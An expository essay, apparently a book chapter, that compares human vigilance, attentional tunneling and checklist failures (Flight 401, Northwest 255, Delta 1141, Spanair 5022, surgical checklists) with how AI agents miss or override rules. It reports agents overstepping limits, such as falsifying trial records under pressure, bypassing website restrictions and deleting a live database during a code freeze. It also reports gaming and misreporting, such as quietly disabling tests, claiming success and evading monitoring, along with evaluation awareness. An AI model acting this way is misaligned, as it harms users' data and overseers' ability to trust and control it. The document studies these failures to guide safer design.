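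That looks like a stricter criterion, but Eliav's data can't establish it. When a question asked for a fact that the text never gave, no model invented an answer in any of 5,760 attempts. Because this equivalent of a false alarm never occurred at any length, caution is as hard to distinguish from lost sensitivity here as in the clock test. Haiku's results do hint at caution. At 64,000 tokens it declined to judge 70 percent of the false claims but still answered nearly every direct question about such facts, so it could evidently find them.

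### Harder tests of long contexts

Looking up a fact is one of the easiest things a model can do with a long text. *LEAPS* (2026) compared three abilities at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Recall stayed fairly steady as the text grew longer, while the ability to track a changing state declined smoothly. The ability to learn a pattern from examples sometimes improved at first, because a longer text contains more examples, and then declined too. Some scores dropped by as much as 80 percent.

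In the online shop, the agent may remember the DATA rule but lose track of which `orders` table holds the only complete copy. How well it tracks state may therefore matter more than whether it can quote the rule.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on texts of at least 128,000 tokens. The closed models did well on several basic tasks, but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks became harder. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that performance fell even between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. All three also made least use of evidence in the middle of the text, so the pattern from 2023 persists in some recent models.

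A rules file sits near the start of the context, where models tend to use information well. A rule that the user adds halfway through a session is worse placed, because it ends up in the middle of the context as later tool results accumulate. However, none of these experiments tested rules. The closed models in them also already have successors, so the results may go out of date as quickly as the early ones on instruction counts did.

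### Do transformers get tired?

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, propose a way to detect when a model's output is deteriorating. At each new token, their Fatigue Index combines three measurements:

$$FI = 0.40\,\phi_A + 0.35\,\phi_E + 0.25\,\phi_D$$

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The first, $\phi_A$, rises as the last layer gives less attention weight to the prompt. The second, $\phi_E$, rises when the model's next-token predictions become unusually certain or uncertain. The third, $\phi_D$, rises as the network's internal representation moves away from its state at the end of the prompt.

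The first term can be high without any deterioration, because the prompt's share of attention tends to shrink as text is added. If the prompt gets 5 percent of the attention, $\phi_A$ is 0.95 and adds 0.38 to the index.

Marwah and colleagues tested nine small models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on outputs of at most 120 tokens. In the main experiments, the index correlated at 0.82 to 0.86 with how much a text repeated itself. It identified the most repetitive texts with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The certainty of the predictions alone scored 0.95. Loss of attention to the prompt, which has the largest weight in the index, scored 0.31. That is below chance because the most repetitive texts tended to come with more attention to the prompt rather than less.

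The index is useful for detecting repetition, but "fatigue" is the wrong word for what it detects. It rises most steeply in the first five tokens, which is far too soon for tiredness, and the experiments included nothing like a rest. Marwah and colleagues themselves call the term an analogy. They also say that the index doesn't cover failures to follow instructions unless these appear as repetition, so a low reading wouldn't show that an agent still follows DATA.

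### Where the comparison breaks down

A person's performance falls with time on task, even when there is nothing to remember. This decline is partly physiological, since stimulants reverse it in rats and caffeine reduces it in jumping spiders. An agent's context, by contrast, doesn't change while it waits an hour for a user's reply. The models Eliav tested failed on a single question about a long text, with no monitoring beforehand, so their failure is more like difficulty searching a larger amount of text than a decline over a long watch.

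Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but not necessarily because there is more text in the context. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the number of dependent steps in a task from 2 to 32, and either left the context as it was, shortened it or padded it with extra text. Padding lowered the success rate but hardly changed how fast it fell with each doubling of the steps. Shortening the context made it fall faster. At the measured rates, an agent that succeeded 90 percent of the time at 2 steps would succeed about 61 percent of the time at 32 steps with its normal context, and about 36 percent with a shortened one.

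Even the first of those declines doesn't necessarily mean that the agent gets worse as it works, since small error rates compound over steps just as they do over rules. To demonstrate a decrement, an experimenter would have to show that the same step fails more often when it comes later. Gamage's results on formatting rules are closer to such a test, and the decline there affected only some rules and some models.

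The rarity of signals also works differently. People become cautious when signals are rare because they learn what to expect during the watch. An agent could in principle learn this from its context, but the long-context experiments don't depend on that. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which studies how models respond to rare anomalies, borrows a hypothesis from vigilance research but explicitly doesn't claim a shared mechanism.

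The decline also differs in shape. In people, most of it happens within 20 to 35 minutes across a wide range of tasks. In Eliav's experiment, Haiku's recall had broken down in one format by 128,000 tokens, while Gemini's was still above 90 percent at 512,000. Sonnet 5 and Gemini have the same million-token window, so an author can't infer the safe length from the window's size.

### Breaks, rotation and artificial signals

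The closest equivalent of a break for an agent is a fresh context, since a pause alone has no effect. A fresh context removes distracting text, but also whatever the agent had learned. Mackworth's participants still knew what a skip looked like after their break, whereas a restarted agent needs its pinned rules and a handover note. The results on shortened contexts suggest restarting only between tasks, when little of the history still matters.

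Context-Folding, a design described in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), is a better counterpart to rotation. The agent opens a separate branch for a subtask and keeps only a short summary when the subtask is finished. Searching forty log files, for example, adds only a few lines to the main context. The summary can still omit a rule, as can happen in any handover.

Adding a second watcher is a related remedy. If two people each miss 20 percent of signals independently, only 4 percent of signals get past both. The evidence on teams is mixed, and some studies found no benefit. Two copies of one model that read the same long context would probably make many of the same mistakes, so a second agent should get a short context with the rule and the proposed command.

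Artificial signals would address the criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before reporting a signal. People detect more when signals are frequent, and people who trained with frequent signals also do better later, when signals are rare. An employer could therefore add harmless test signals to a watch when real ones are rare. There is little reason to do this to an agent during a task, because long-context failures don't seem to come from signals being rare. Fake emergencies would also add text to the context and might teach the agent to distrust real ones.

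All three remedies do apply to the person who supervises the agent. Someone who approves hundreds of routine commands while watching for one dangerous deletion has much the same job as Mackworth's participants. That person needs short shifts and breaks, and an occasional planted deletion would show whether they are still reading what they approve.

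## Attentional tunneling under goal pressure

Mackworth's participants missed signals while almost nothing was happening, but people also miss signals when they are busy solving a problem. Attentional tunneling means staying fixed on one task or source of information for so long that other important ones go unnoticed. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and Amy Alexander, who study pilots' attention, defined "so long" as longer than is optimal, given the expected consequences of neglecting everything else. For example, studying a map for thirty seconds may be harmless at cruising altitude but far too long during a landing.

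In *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, Wickens (2005) reviews evidence on the conditions that cause tunneling, including realistic three-dimensional displays, too much trust in automation, and dealing with a fault.

Tunneling is easy to confuse with plan continuation (pressing on with a plan that no longer fits the situation) and with a deliberate trade-off (knowingly breaking a rule for the sake of something else). Suppose three drivers pass a "road closed" sign. The first is searching for a house number and doesn't see it. The second sees it, but is a mile from home on a familiar route and assumes the road crew forgot to take it away. The third believes the sign but drives on because a passenger needs a hospital. A bigger sign would help only the first driver.

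### Four minutes with a faulty light

Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 is a well-documented case of tunneling. *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the flight's last minutes from its recorders. On the night of 29 December 1972, the aircraft was approaching Miami when the green light that confirms a locked nose wheel did not come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and switched on the autopilot. The first officer took out the light's lens assembly, which jammed when he tried to put it back. The captain helped him and sent the third crew member below the cockpit to check the wheel by eye.

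Almost five minutes before the crash, one of the pilots may have switched off altitude hold by nudging the control wheel. The pilots later reduced engine power, and the aircraft began to sink.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:38:56 | The captain and first officer begin a two-minute discussion of how the light fits together |
| 23:40:38 | A half-second chime signals that the aircraft is 250 feet off its altitude, and nobody comments or corrects it |
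| 23:41:40 | A controller, who has just seen a reading of 900 feet, asks how things are coming along |
| 23:42:05 | The first officer says, "We did something to the altitude" |
| 23:42:07 | He asks, "We're still at two thousand, right?" |
| 23:42:12 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors died later. The light had failed because both its bulbs had burned out.

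The NTSB concluded that the crew didn't hear the chime. Their silence doesn't prove this, since a crew that heard the chime and dismissed it would probably have been silent too. The first officer gave better evidence 89 seconds later, when he asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. He would hardly have asked if he had known they were descending, and nobody on board had a reason to accept the descent.

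The chime was also easy to miss because it sounded only once, and on Eastern's aircraft the amber light that should have kept flashing didn't work below 2,500 feet. The controller's question might have helped if it had mentioned altitude, but his equipment sometimes showed wrong readings for a few seconds, and the crew's reply sounded normal. The NTSB recommended making the light flash at every altitude. It also found that the captain had failed to make sure one pilot was always watching the instruments, a problem a better light wouldn't solve.

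In a 2014 experiment, Frédéric Dehais and colleagues had 28 private pilots make two landings in a simulator, each with an alarm. Every pilot noticed the alarm in the ordinary landing, but 11 failed to report it or react properly when they also had to deal with windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Poor hearing can't explain the difference, because the same pilots noticed the alarm when they were less busy. Practice seemed to help, since only three of the pilots who had the ordinary landing first missed the alarm in the windshear landing.

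### Rules that ask an agent to stop

For an agent, the job its user has asked it to finish is the equivalent of the faulty light. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied agents whose job could conflict with a rule. Some open-source projects ban contributions made with AI. Others require contributors to disclose the use of AI, run certain checks, or leave a step to a human. The study gave four agents 106 bugs to fix in 49 such projects and required them to deliver each fix with a description, as if submitting it.

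In one condition, the rule stayed wherever the project kept it. In another, the researchers quoted it word for word in AGENTS.md. After an agent broke a rule, they also sent it one message naming the clause. The table shows the range across the four agents, and the last column gives the share of failed runs that the agent corrected after this message.

| What the rule demands | Rule left in place | Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | Put right after feedback |
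|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Refuse the task | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Hand a step to a human | 0% | no estimate | 0–33% |

The zeros in the second column don't show that agents defied anything, since these are the agents that hardly ever opened the policy file.

The results with the ban quoted are harder to explain that way. The ban was then in the context from the start, yet agents refused in only 3 of 116 runs, all of them by GPT-5.5. After feedback, agents withdrew their work in 13 of 117 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in none of its 30. (The paper's abstract says that agents never refused under any condition, which slightly overstates these results.)

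Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work but resist ones that undo it. This resembles plan continuation, in which a crew close to the runway keeps going after the weather has changed. But the agents may also have read the ban differently. The user had asked for the fix and the project had imposed the ban, so an agent could reasonably write the fix and let the user decide whether to submit it. The feedback may have been ambiguous too. Yang and colleagues describe it in one place as a request to fix the submission and in others as a request to withdraw, and an agent told to fix its submission has a reason to keep it.

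The samples are also small. A result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6 percent, and each agent had only nine or ten valid runs on rules about handing over a step. The paper also suggests that stronger models resist withdrawal more, but the difference between the two models it compared in the same harness, 0 of 30 against 2 of 30, could easily be due to chance.

### Benchmarks that add performance pressure

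*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) puts agents in 40 simulated jobs where honest work may fall short of a target. In one, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and may invite only those who meet the medical criteria. The user wants at least 50 invitations a day, but only 30 patients qualify. An agent running MiniMax M2.7 noted that the other 25 had lab results above the limit. It then decided without evidence that these results might be data-entry errors and falsified the records.

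Each job came in two versions. The mandated version required the outcome ("We must ensure that..."), and the incentivised version only described what depended on that outcome. A panel of language models judged whether the agent had intentionally broken a constraint. Across twelve models, the share of runs with a violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20, and it was at least 25 percent for most models.

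Across all the models' paired runs, agents committed violations in 34 percent of the mandated versions and 29 percent of the incentivised ones, so an explicit demand added fairly little. Both versions still included a target, however, so the benchmark can't show how many violations the pressure caused. The setting seemed to matter more than the explicit demand. Agents manipulated data in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal article, but in only 4.5 percent when preparing a grant renewal with nearly the same tools and checks.

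Newer models weren't always safer. The violation rate fell in five of the nine model families that the researchers compared across generations, but it rose from 6.3 percent in GPT-5.1 to 21.2 percent in GPT-5.5.

Pressure can also build up without a demanding user. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes tasks that become impossible within the rules, such as a trip that can only be completed in time by plane when the policy forbids flying. The right response is to explain why the task can't be done. Jiang and Tang argue that agents under this pressure recognise the rule and then rationalise an exception, and that stronger reasoning makes this worse.

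Their preliminary experiment doesn't establish that. They stretched travel-planning tasks beyond 50 steps or made the tools unreliable, and in both cases agents met fewer of the constraints. But neither change forced agents to choose between the task and the constraints. The agents may simply have lost track of the constraints in a longer and messier context.

An agent that breaks more rules under pressure may be tunneling or making a trade-off. If it is tunneling, a noon deadline keeps it from considering a rule at all. If it is making a trade-off, it considers the rule but the deadline makes breaking it seem worthwhile. Violations would rise in either case, so the rise alone doesn't show which one happened.

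Test results may also exaggerate how often agents fail in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may treat a restriction as part of the problem it is meant to solve.

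### Two cases outside the benchmarks

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites and servers, some run by US government agencies. In one category of cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. In another, it reached data the owner had put behind a token or a fee. In most cases, it met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

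These cases differ from Flight 401 because the agent must have noticed the obstacle to work around it, though it may have misunderstood it. A failed request can mean that a server is faulty or that its owner wants to keep visitors out, and trying another route is sensible only in the first case. Telling agents to treat an unexplained refusal as deliberate could help prevent this mistake, but it would also make them give up on some harmless faults.

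In the other case, in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had explicitly declared a code freeze, which meant no changes without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked at some empty query results and had violated his instructions. It also told him, incorrectly, that he couldn't restore the data.

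This answer is weak evidence, although people have quoted it as a confession. The agent gave it after the deletion, when Lemkin had just pointed out the breach, and the agent's claim about restoring the data shows that its account was unreliable. The answer shows that the agent could connect the deletion to the freeze once Lemkin had asked. The agent may have overridden the freeze, or the instruction may have had no influence at the moment of deletion. The agent may also have thought that "code freeze" covered the program and not the database.

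### Did the agent miss the rule or override it?

An agent's trace, the log of everything it read, wrote and did, can settle part of this question. It shows whether the rule was in the context. It may also contain text from before the action, like the first officer's question about altitude, that fits only one explanation.

Suppose the online shop's agent deletes rows from `shop_live` at 11:55, with a deadline at noon. If it first wrote "the user wants to approve deletions, but there's no time to ask", it noticed DATA and overrode it. If it wrote "this is the test copy, so I can delete it", it mistook `shop_live` for the test copy. If it wrote only "clearing the old rows", the trace doesn't show which happened, because a model doesn't write out everything that influences it.

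*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found cases in which the agent had plainly registered the problem. In one, an agent noted that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that it had converted the tests. Other agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests but quietly did so anyway. Severe cases of misrepresenting success occurred in about 2 percent of sessions, as did severe cases of evading monitoring.

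Jiang and Tang point out that a model's explanations don't necessarily reflect how it reached a decision. When an agent writes that a deadline justifies an exception to a rule, this shows that the agent considered the rule, but not that the deadline caused it to make the exception.

Asking the model afterwards is even less informative. Li and colleagues had models judge their own violating runs. The models rated 83 percent of these runs unethical when pooled, with a range from 61 to 96 percent. Li and colleagues call this "deliberative misalignment" and take it as a sign that models recognise violations but don't act on them. That reading is fair, but the ratings don't show that the agent recognised the violation while committing it. GPT-4o likewise could say where the cello was when asked, but often failed to mention it in time.

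Researchers can also look inside the network for signs of a safety rule. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) describes how Anthropic looked for internal signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 treats a situation as a test. An investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judging model scored whether awareness of being tested was connected to a specific choice, which it was in 43 percent of the audit transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The same objection would apply to a search for a safety rule, since a rule can be active in the network and have little effect on the decision.

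A more direct test is to change the context and run the decision again. Anthropic did this after more serious incidents in cybersecurity exercises. One possible explanation was that the model thought it was in a simulation, so researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm but still took offensive actions, so missing the danger can't be the whole explanation.

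In the shop example, an experimenter could restart the session from just before the deletion and insert the sentence "DATA applies to this command". If the agent still deletes the rows about as often, it is overriding the rule. If it stops deleting them, the result is less conclusive, because the sentence may have reminded the agent of the rule or made the rule seem more important than the deadline.

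### What to change in each case

When agents miss a rule, better wording or a reminder just before the risky step may help. The team can also give someone else the job of monitoring, which the captain of Flight 401 failed to do. A second agent with a short context would also suit this job because it has no deadline to distract it.

An agent that overrides a rule already has the information, so the team has to change what the agent stands to lose by obeying. Many task descriptions mention only one successful outcome. Yang and colleagues argue that "do not contribute here" and "hand this back to a human" should count as success, and suggest training models that way. An author can at least say so in the specification:

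> If you can't finish by noon without deleting rows, stop and report what is left. A clear report counts as a finished job.

None of these experiments tested such a sentence, and an agent might use it to abandon work it could have finished safely. Jiang and Tang propose separating the decision about what is allowed from the signals that create pressure. In the shop, a model that never sees the deadline could decide whether a deletion needs approval.

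A team often won't know which explanation is right, and letting an agent take an irreversible action is a poor way to find out. Replit responded to Lemkin's case by separating development databases from live ones. That kind of protection doesn't depend on whether the agent missed, misread or overrode the freeze.

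## Checklists: how they work, how they are skipped and whether they help

People can miss a step because its usual cue never came, because the last shift didn't tell them about it, or because a faulty light distracted the whole crew. A checklist can catch the omission in each case if someone runs it and looks at every item. Pilots sometimes don't run the list, or run it without looking at every item, and airliners have crashed as a result.

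### Two ways to run a checklist

With a read-and-do list, the user reads each line and carries it out before moving on to the next. With a do-then-confirm list, the user does the whole job from memory and then checks it against the list. Airline pilots typically set up the cockpit by moving across its panels in a fixed order, called a flow, and then run a shorter list of the most important items.

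Degani and Wiener point out in *Cockpit Checklists* that do-then-confirm gives each item two chances to be done. If a phone call interrupts someone using a read-and-do list and they resume one line too low, no later check would reveal the skipped line. Airlines therefore use do-then-confirm for most routine checklists and keep read-and-do mainly for emergencies.

In a challenge-and-response checklist, one pilot reads out "landing gear", and the other looks at the indicator and answers "down, three green", meaning three green lights show the wheels are locked in place. The first pilot then looks too. This gives the crew another chance to catch a mistake, but only if both pilots actually look.

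### Design rules from the cockpit

Airlines used checklists for decades with little research on how to design them. Earl Wiener testified at a hearing on a 1987 crash that he knew of no such research. He and Asaf Degani then watched 42 crews on 72 flights, interviewed pilots from seven airlines and searched three accident and incident databases. Their design guidelines are expert advice rather than experimental results, because they didn't set out to measure how well different designs work.

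Degani and Wiener's first concern was length. The engine-start checklist on some older aircraft had 76 items. Pilots complained of skipping items on long lists, and crews tended to save time by setting each item as they read it, so the list no longer served as a second check. Degani and Wiener recommend splitting a long list by phase of flight and grouping its items by system. Boeing shortened the 757's lists by leaving out anything that the aircraft's computer already monitored, but some airlines put those items back because computers can fail.

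Checklist items should follow the layout of the cockpit, so that skipping one breaks a familiar movement of the eyes and hands. Pilots should also touch or point to each control. When these principles conflict, Degani and Wiener usually give priority to putting critical items first, because the later an item comes, the more likely it is that an interruption has already occurred. If there is a 2 percent chance of an interruption at each item, the crew has only a 67 percent chance of finishing the first twenty undisturbed ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$).

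Items should also come up when the crew can complete them. In one incident, a crew in Denver reached the fuel item before anyone had fuelled the aircraft. They postponed it, finished the rest of the list and took off without going back to it. About ten minutes later they noticed and had to turn back. The pilot who reported this estimated that fuelling finished after the checklist on three quarters of the airline's departures from Denver, so crews there routinely had to remember an unfinished item.

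Answers should state a value, such as "30.10" for the altimeter setting, because anyone can say "checked" without looking. The last line should be a completion call, such as "taxi checklist complete". A paper list looks the same whether or not anyone has finished it, so the call may be a distracted pilot's only sign that the list is done.

Degani and Wiener also recommend repeating a very few "killer items" if new information might change their setting. Omitting any one of these items could by itself cause an accident. They acknowledge that repetition conflicts with keeping lists short, and that crews may stop taking an item seriously if they check it too often.

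### Three take-offs without flaps

Flaps are panels on the back of an airliner's wing, and slats are panels on the front. Both extend to give more lift at low speed. The three crews below tried to take off with them retracted. Each crew had a checklist that included the flaps, and each aircraft had a warning system that should have sounded.

Northwest Airlines Flight 255 left its gate in Detroit on the evening of 16 August 1987. The first officer normally extended the flaps soon after the aircraft began to taxi. According to the NTSB, he was busy at that point with a recorded weather and runway message, and then with checking whether the aircraft was light enough for a newly assigned runway. The captain missed a turn on the way to that runway.

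Flaps were the first item on the taxi checklist, where Degani and Wiener later recommended putting critical items, but the crew never started the list. The captain should have called for it, and the first officer should have prompted him when he didn't. The NTSB noted that this checklist lacked a clear cue. Crews run the before-start list when the cabin door closes and the before-take-off list when they reach the runway, but they can run the taxi list at any point in between. They usually finished it within a minute or two. By the time this crew had dealt with the runway change, the aircraft was well past the place where crews usually ran the list, and they probably believed they had already done it.

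The crew had one more clue when the automatic throttle wouldn't engage at the start of the take-off. They hadn't set its mode, which was also on the taxi checklist. They fixed the throttle and continued. The aircraft barely climbed, hit a light pole and crashed, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. If the slats alone had been partly extended, it would have cleared the pole by at least 400 feet.

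The take-off warning had no electrical power. The NTSB traced the fault to a circuit breaker but couldn't determine whether someone had opened it, it had tripped, or it had failed to conduct while closed. The crew had spent about two seconds on the checklist item for circuit breakers, although this one may have opened after the check. The warning unit's fault light didn't reveal the problem because it responded to internal failures, not to a loss of power.

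A year later, on 31 August 1988, the crew of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 in Dallas did run the flap check. The second officer called "flaps", and the first officer answered "fifteen, fifteen, green light" in less than a second, according to the accident report that Degani and Wiener quote. But the flaps were up, and fourteen people died in the crash.

That answer stated values, as the guidelines recommend, but flaps are usually at 15 degrees for take-off and the light is always green. A pilot can recite an answer that never changes as easily as the word "checked". The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation*, a letter to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, reports that the first and second officers each described other occasions when crews had answered the flap item with what they expected to see.

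The warning system on this aircraft had a badly adjusted switch with dirty contacts. Three weeks before the crash, an inspection had found the warning horn weak and intermittent. Mechanics replaced the horn, which is easy to reach, and the system passed a test. The old horn later worked perfectly in the repair shop, so the fault may have been in the switch. After the Detroit crash, the FAA had approved a bulletin asking inspectors to review take-off warnings. It reached the office responsible for Delta the day before the Dallas crash, and an inspector mailed it to the airline two weeks later.

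Spanair Flight 5022, operated with the same type of aircraft as Northwest 255, crashed in Madrid on 20 August 2008, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. On the first trip to the runway, its flaps were at 11 degrees, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. According to Lacagnina's (2012) summary of the final report by Spain's accident investigators, the crew then abandoned the take-off because of a high temperature reading and returned to the ramp. When they taxied out again after an hour's delay, they skipped critical checklist items and left the flaps retracted.

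The encyclopedia article *Spanair Flight 5022* describes two checklist failures during the crew's second attempt to depart. The crew left out the flap item on the list after engine start. On the final list before take-off, the copilot repeated the correct flap values without checking them. The crew had already prepared the aircraft for take-off once that day, so he may have mistaken his memory of the first preparation for the second.

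The warning didn't sound, and investigators found that the reason "could not be reliably established" (Aviation Safety Network). One possible cause was a relay that served both the warning system and the heater of the faulty temperature probe. If the relay was the cause, the probe fault that sent the crew back to the ramp was also a sign that the warning system had failed.

The guidelines recommend repeating the flap check, but that didn't save this flight, because two checks are much less useful if the same circumstances cause both to fail. Suppose crews forget the flaps on one flight in 10,000 and a checklist misses one such error in 100. If the failures are independent, one flight in a million reaches the runway without flaps. But if the interruption that makes a pilot forget the flaps also makes the crew neglect the checklist half the time, one flight in 20,000 does.

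Although the warning failed in all three accidents, take-off warnings may be reliable in general. When a warning works, the crew stops on the runway and there is no crash to investigate. Pilots have filed many reports of such rejected take-offs. Crashes are also a biased sample of how checklists perform. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) counts 27 major US accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators blamed mainly on the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist didn't catch it, but the count excludes flights on which a checklist did catch a forgotten task.

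### What an observer saw on sixty flights

Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines to see how crews use checklists when nothing goes wrong. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports 899 departures from written procedure, 194 of which involved checklists.

| What happened with the checklist | Times seen |
|---|---|
| The crew used a do-then-confirm list as read-and-do | 48 |
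| A pilot answered without looking first, or gave a wrong answer | 43 |
| A pilot left out an item, part of an item or the completion call, or used the wrong words | 42 |
| A pilot started the list at a bad time | 31 |
| A pilot recited the list from memory | 17 |
| A pilot failed to call for the list | 13 |

This works out to about three per flight, which is few compared with the number of opportunities for error. One airline had ten checklists with 197 items, and a pilot could get each item wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman estimate an error rate well below 1 percent. The deviations were also spread unevenly, as 31 of the flights had two or fewer and the others had up to 13.

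Checklists helped crews catch some errors. One captain forgot to tune a navigation radio before the approach, and the crew discovered it when they reached that item on the list. But crews corrected only 14 percent of errors in using the checklist itself, compared with 35 percent of errors in flying and operating the aircraft. When a checklist was missing, the other pilot suggested running it in 10 of the 13 cases. Crews corrected only 1 of the 48 cases in which someone had skipped the first pass and used the list as read-and-do. A crew that does this still reads every item aloud and gives every answer, so it sounds much like a crew using the checklist correctly.

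A pilot may answer a checklist item from memory, having set the control a moment earlier. Or the pilot may look at the switch and see it in the position it was in on thousands of other flights, even when it is not. Dismukes and Berman call the second error "looking without seeing", and it may explain why one captain answered "On" for an air valve that was off. Telling pilots to look would help with the first error but not the second. One first officer slowed himself down by pointing at each switch on the overhead panel as he named it, which also drew the captain's attention to it.

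The counts are approximate. A single observer judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, and couldn't always tell a slip from a deliberate shortcut. The crews knew he was there and why, so they may have been more careful than usual. In a sample of 31 flights, 89 percent of deviations had no visible consequence, so pilots who skip a check rarely see a result that would give them a reason to stop.

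### Surgical checklists

Surgeons adopted checklists partly because of aviation's example. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the count of sponges and needles. The team confirms them aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the WHO surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, with 3,733 patients before its introduction and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and complications from 11 to 7 percent. A review, *Surgical checklists*, gives these as reductions of 47 and 36 percent. But the study had no comparison hospitals, and staff knew researchers were recording their results. Extra training, closer attention or an unrelated improvement could explain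 part of the drop.

The largest study found no statistically significant change in deaths or complications. After Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly whether they used a surgical checklist, Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before the checklist's introduction with the three months after at 101 hospitals. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* gives the sample as 109,341 patients before and 106,360 after. Adjusted for differences between the patients, deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. The odds ratio for deaths was 0.91 (95 percent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), which rules out a halving of deaths like the one Haynes and colleagues found, but not a reduction of up to a fifth.

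Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher, argued that the checklist probably failed in Ontario because staff hadn't really used it. Hospitals reported almost complete use, but a nurse can tick a box for a conversation that never took place. Three months may also be too short for surgical teams to change how they work. This is a plausible defence of the checklist, but not of requiring hospitals to report its use, because Ontario's results are the better guide to what happens when a health ministry orders staff to fill in a form.

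Other results are just as mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety*, a review of 25 studies, includes a US hospital study in which wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 percent. Infections in six other specialties didn't change significantly, and neither did deaths. Even if the checklist had no effect, testing seven specialties at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one significant result about 30 percent of the time.

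A randomised trial provides better evidence that the checklist itself can help. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, so some used it while others still worked without it. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. The staff knew which group they were in, but this design makes general improvement over time a much less likely explanation for the fall.

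### A checklist as part of a larger programme

The best-known checklist in intensive care comes from Michigan, where Pronovost and colleagues (2006) tried to reduce bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins. The programme promoted five practices: washing hands, covering the patient with sterile drapes and wearing sterile clothing, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin, and removing lines that patients no longer need. In 103 intensive-care units, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of line use to zero within three months. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 over about a year and a half.

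Along with the checklist, the units put the supplies on a single cart, trained staff, received reports of their infection rates and let nurses stop a doctor who skipped a step. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much each measure contributed, or how far infections would have fallen anyway. Infections also fell in intensive-care units in England that adopted a similar programme, but no faster after staff received the training than before.

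The nurses' authority to halt the procedure may have been the most important addition. An observer who can stop the doctor is much more effective than one who can only record that the doctor skipped a step. In the cockpit, first officers pointed out 12 percent of the deviations by captains who were flying, while captains pointed out 28 percent of those by first officers.

### Lists that agents write for themselves

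Coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex have given agents a to-do tool. The agent writes down the steps of its task, marks one as in progress, and then as completed when it considers the step finished. This is a read-and-do list that the same model writes, reads and checks.

Such a list can help an agent keep its place, which is useful because models track a changing state less well as their context grows. It also shows the user the plan. But the list can't catch a step that the agent left out when writing it. If the online shop's agent left out the DATA rule, it can complete every item and still delete rows without asking.

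The author of an agent's specification writes its self-check list. Anthropic tested something similar in 2025 on simulated airline customer-service tasks. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a tool for writing down its thoughts and instructed it, before acting, to use the tool to list the rules that applied, check that it had all the necessary information, and verify that the planned action complied. The success rate rose from 37 to 57 percent. The tool helped much less without the instructions.

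That is a large gain, but the instructions also included worked examples of the airline's rules, which may account for some of it. The model is also old, and newer models reason before they act without a special tool. The score measured whether the agent completed the customer's task correctly, so the test doesn't show how often the checks stopped a harmful action.

### Declaring success without checking

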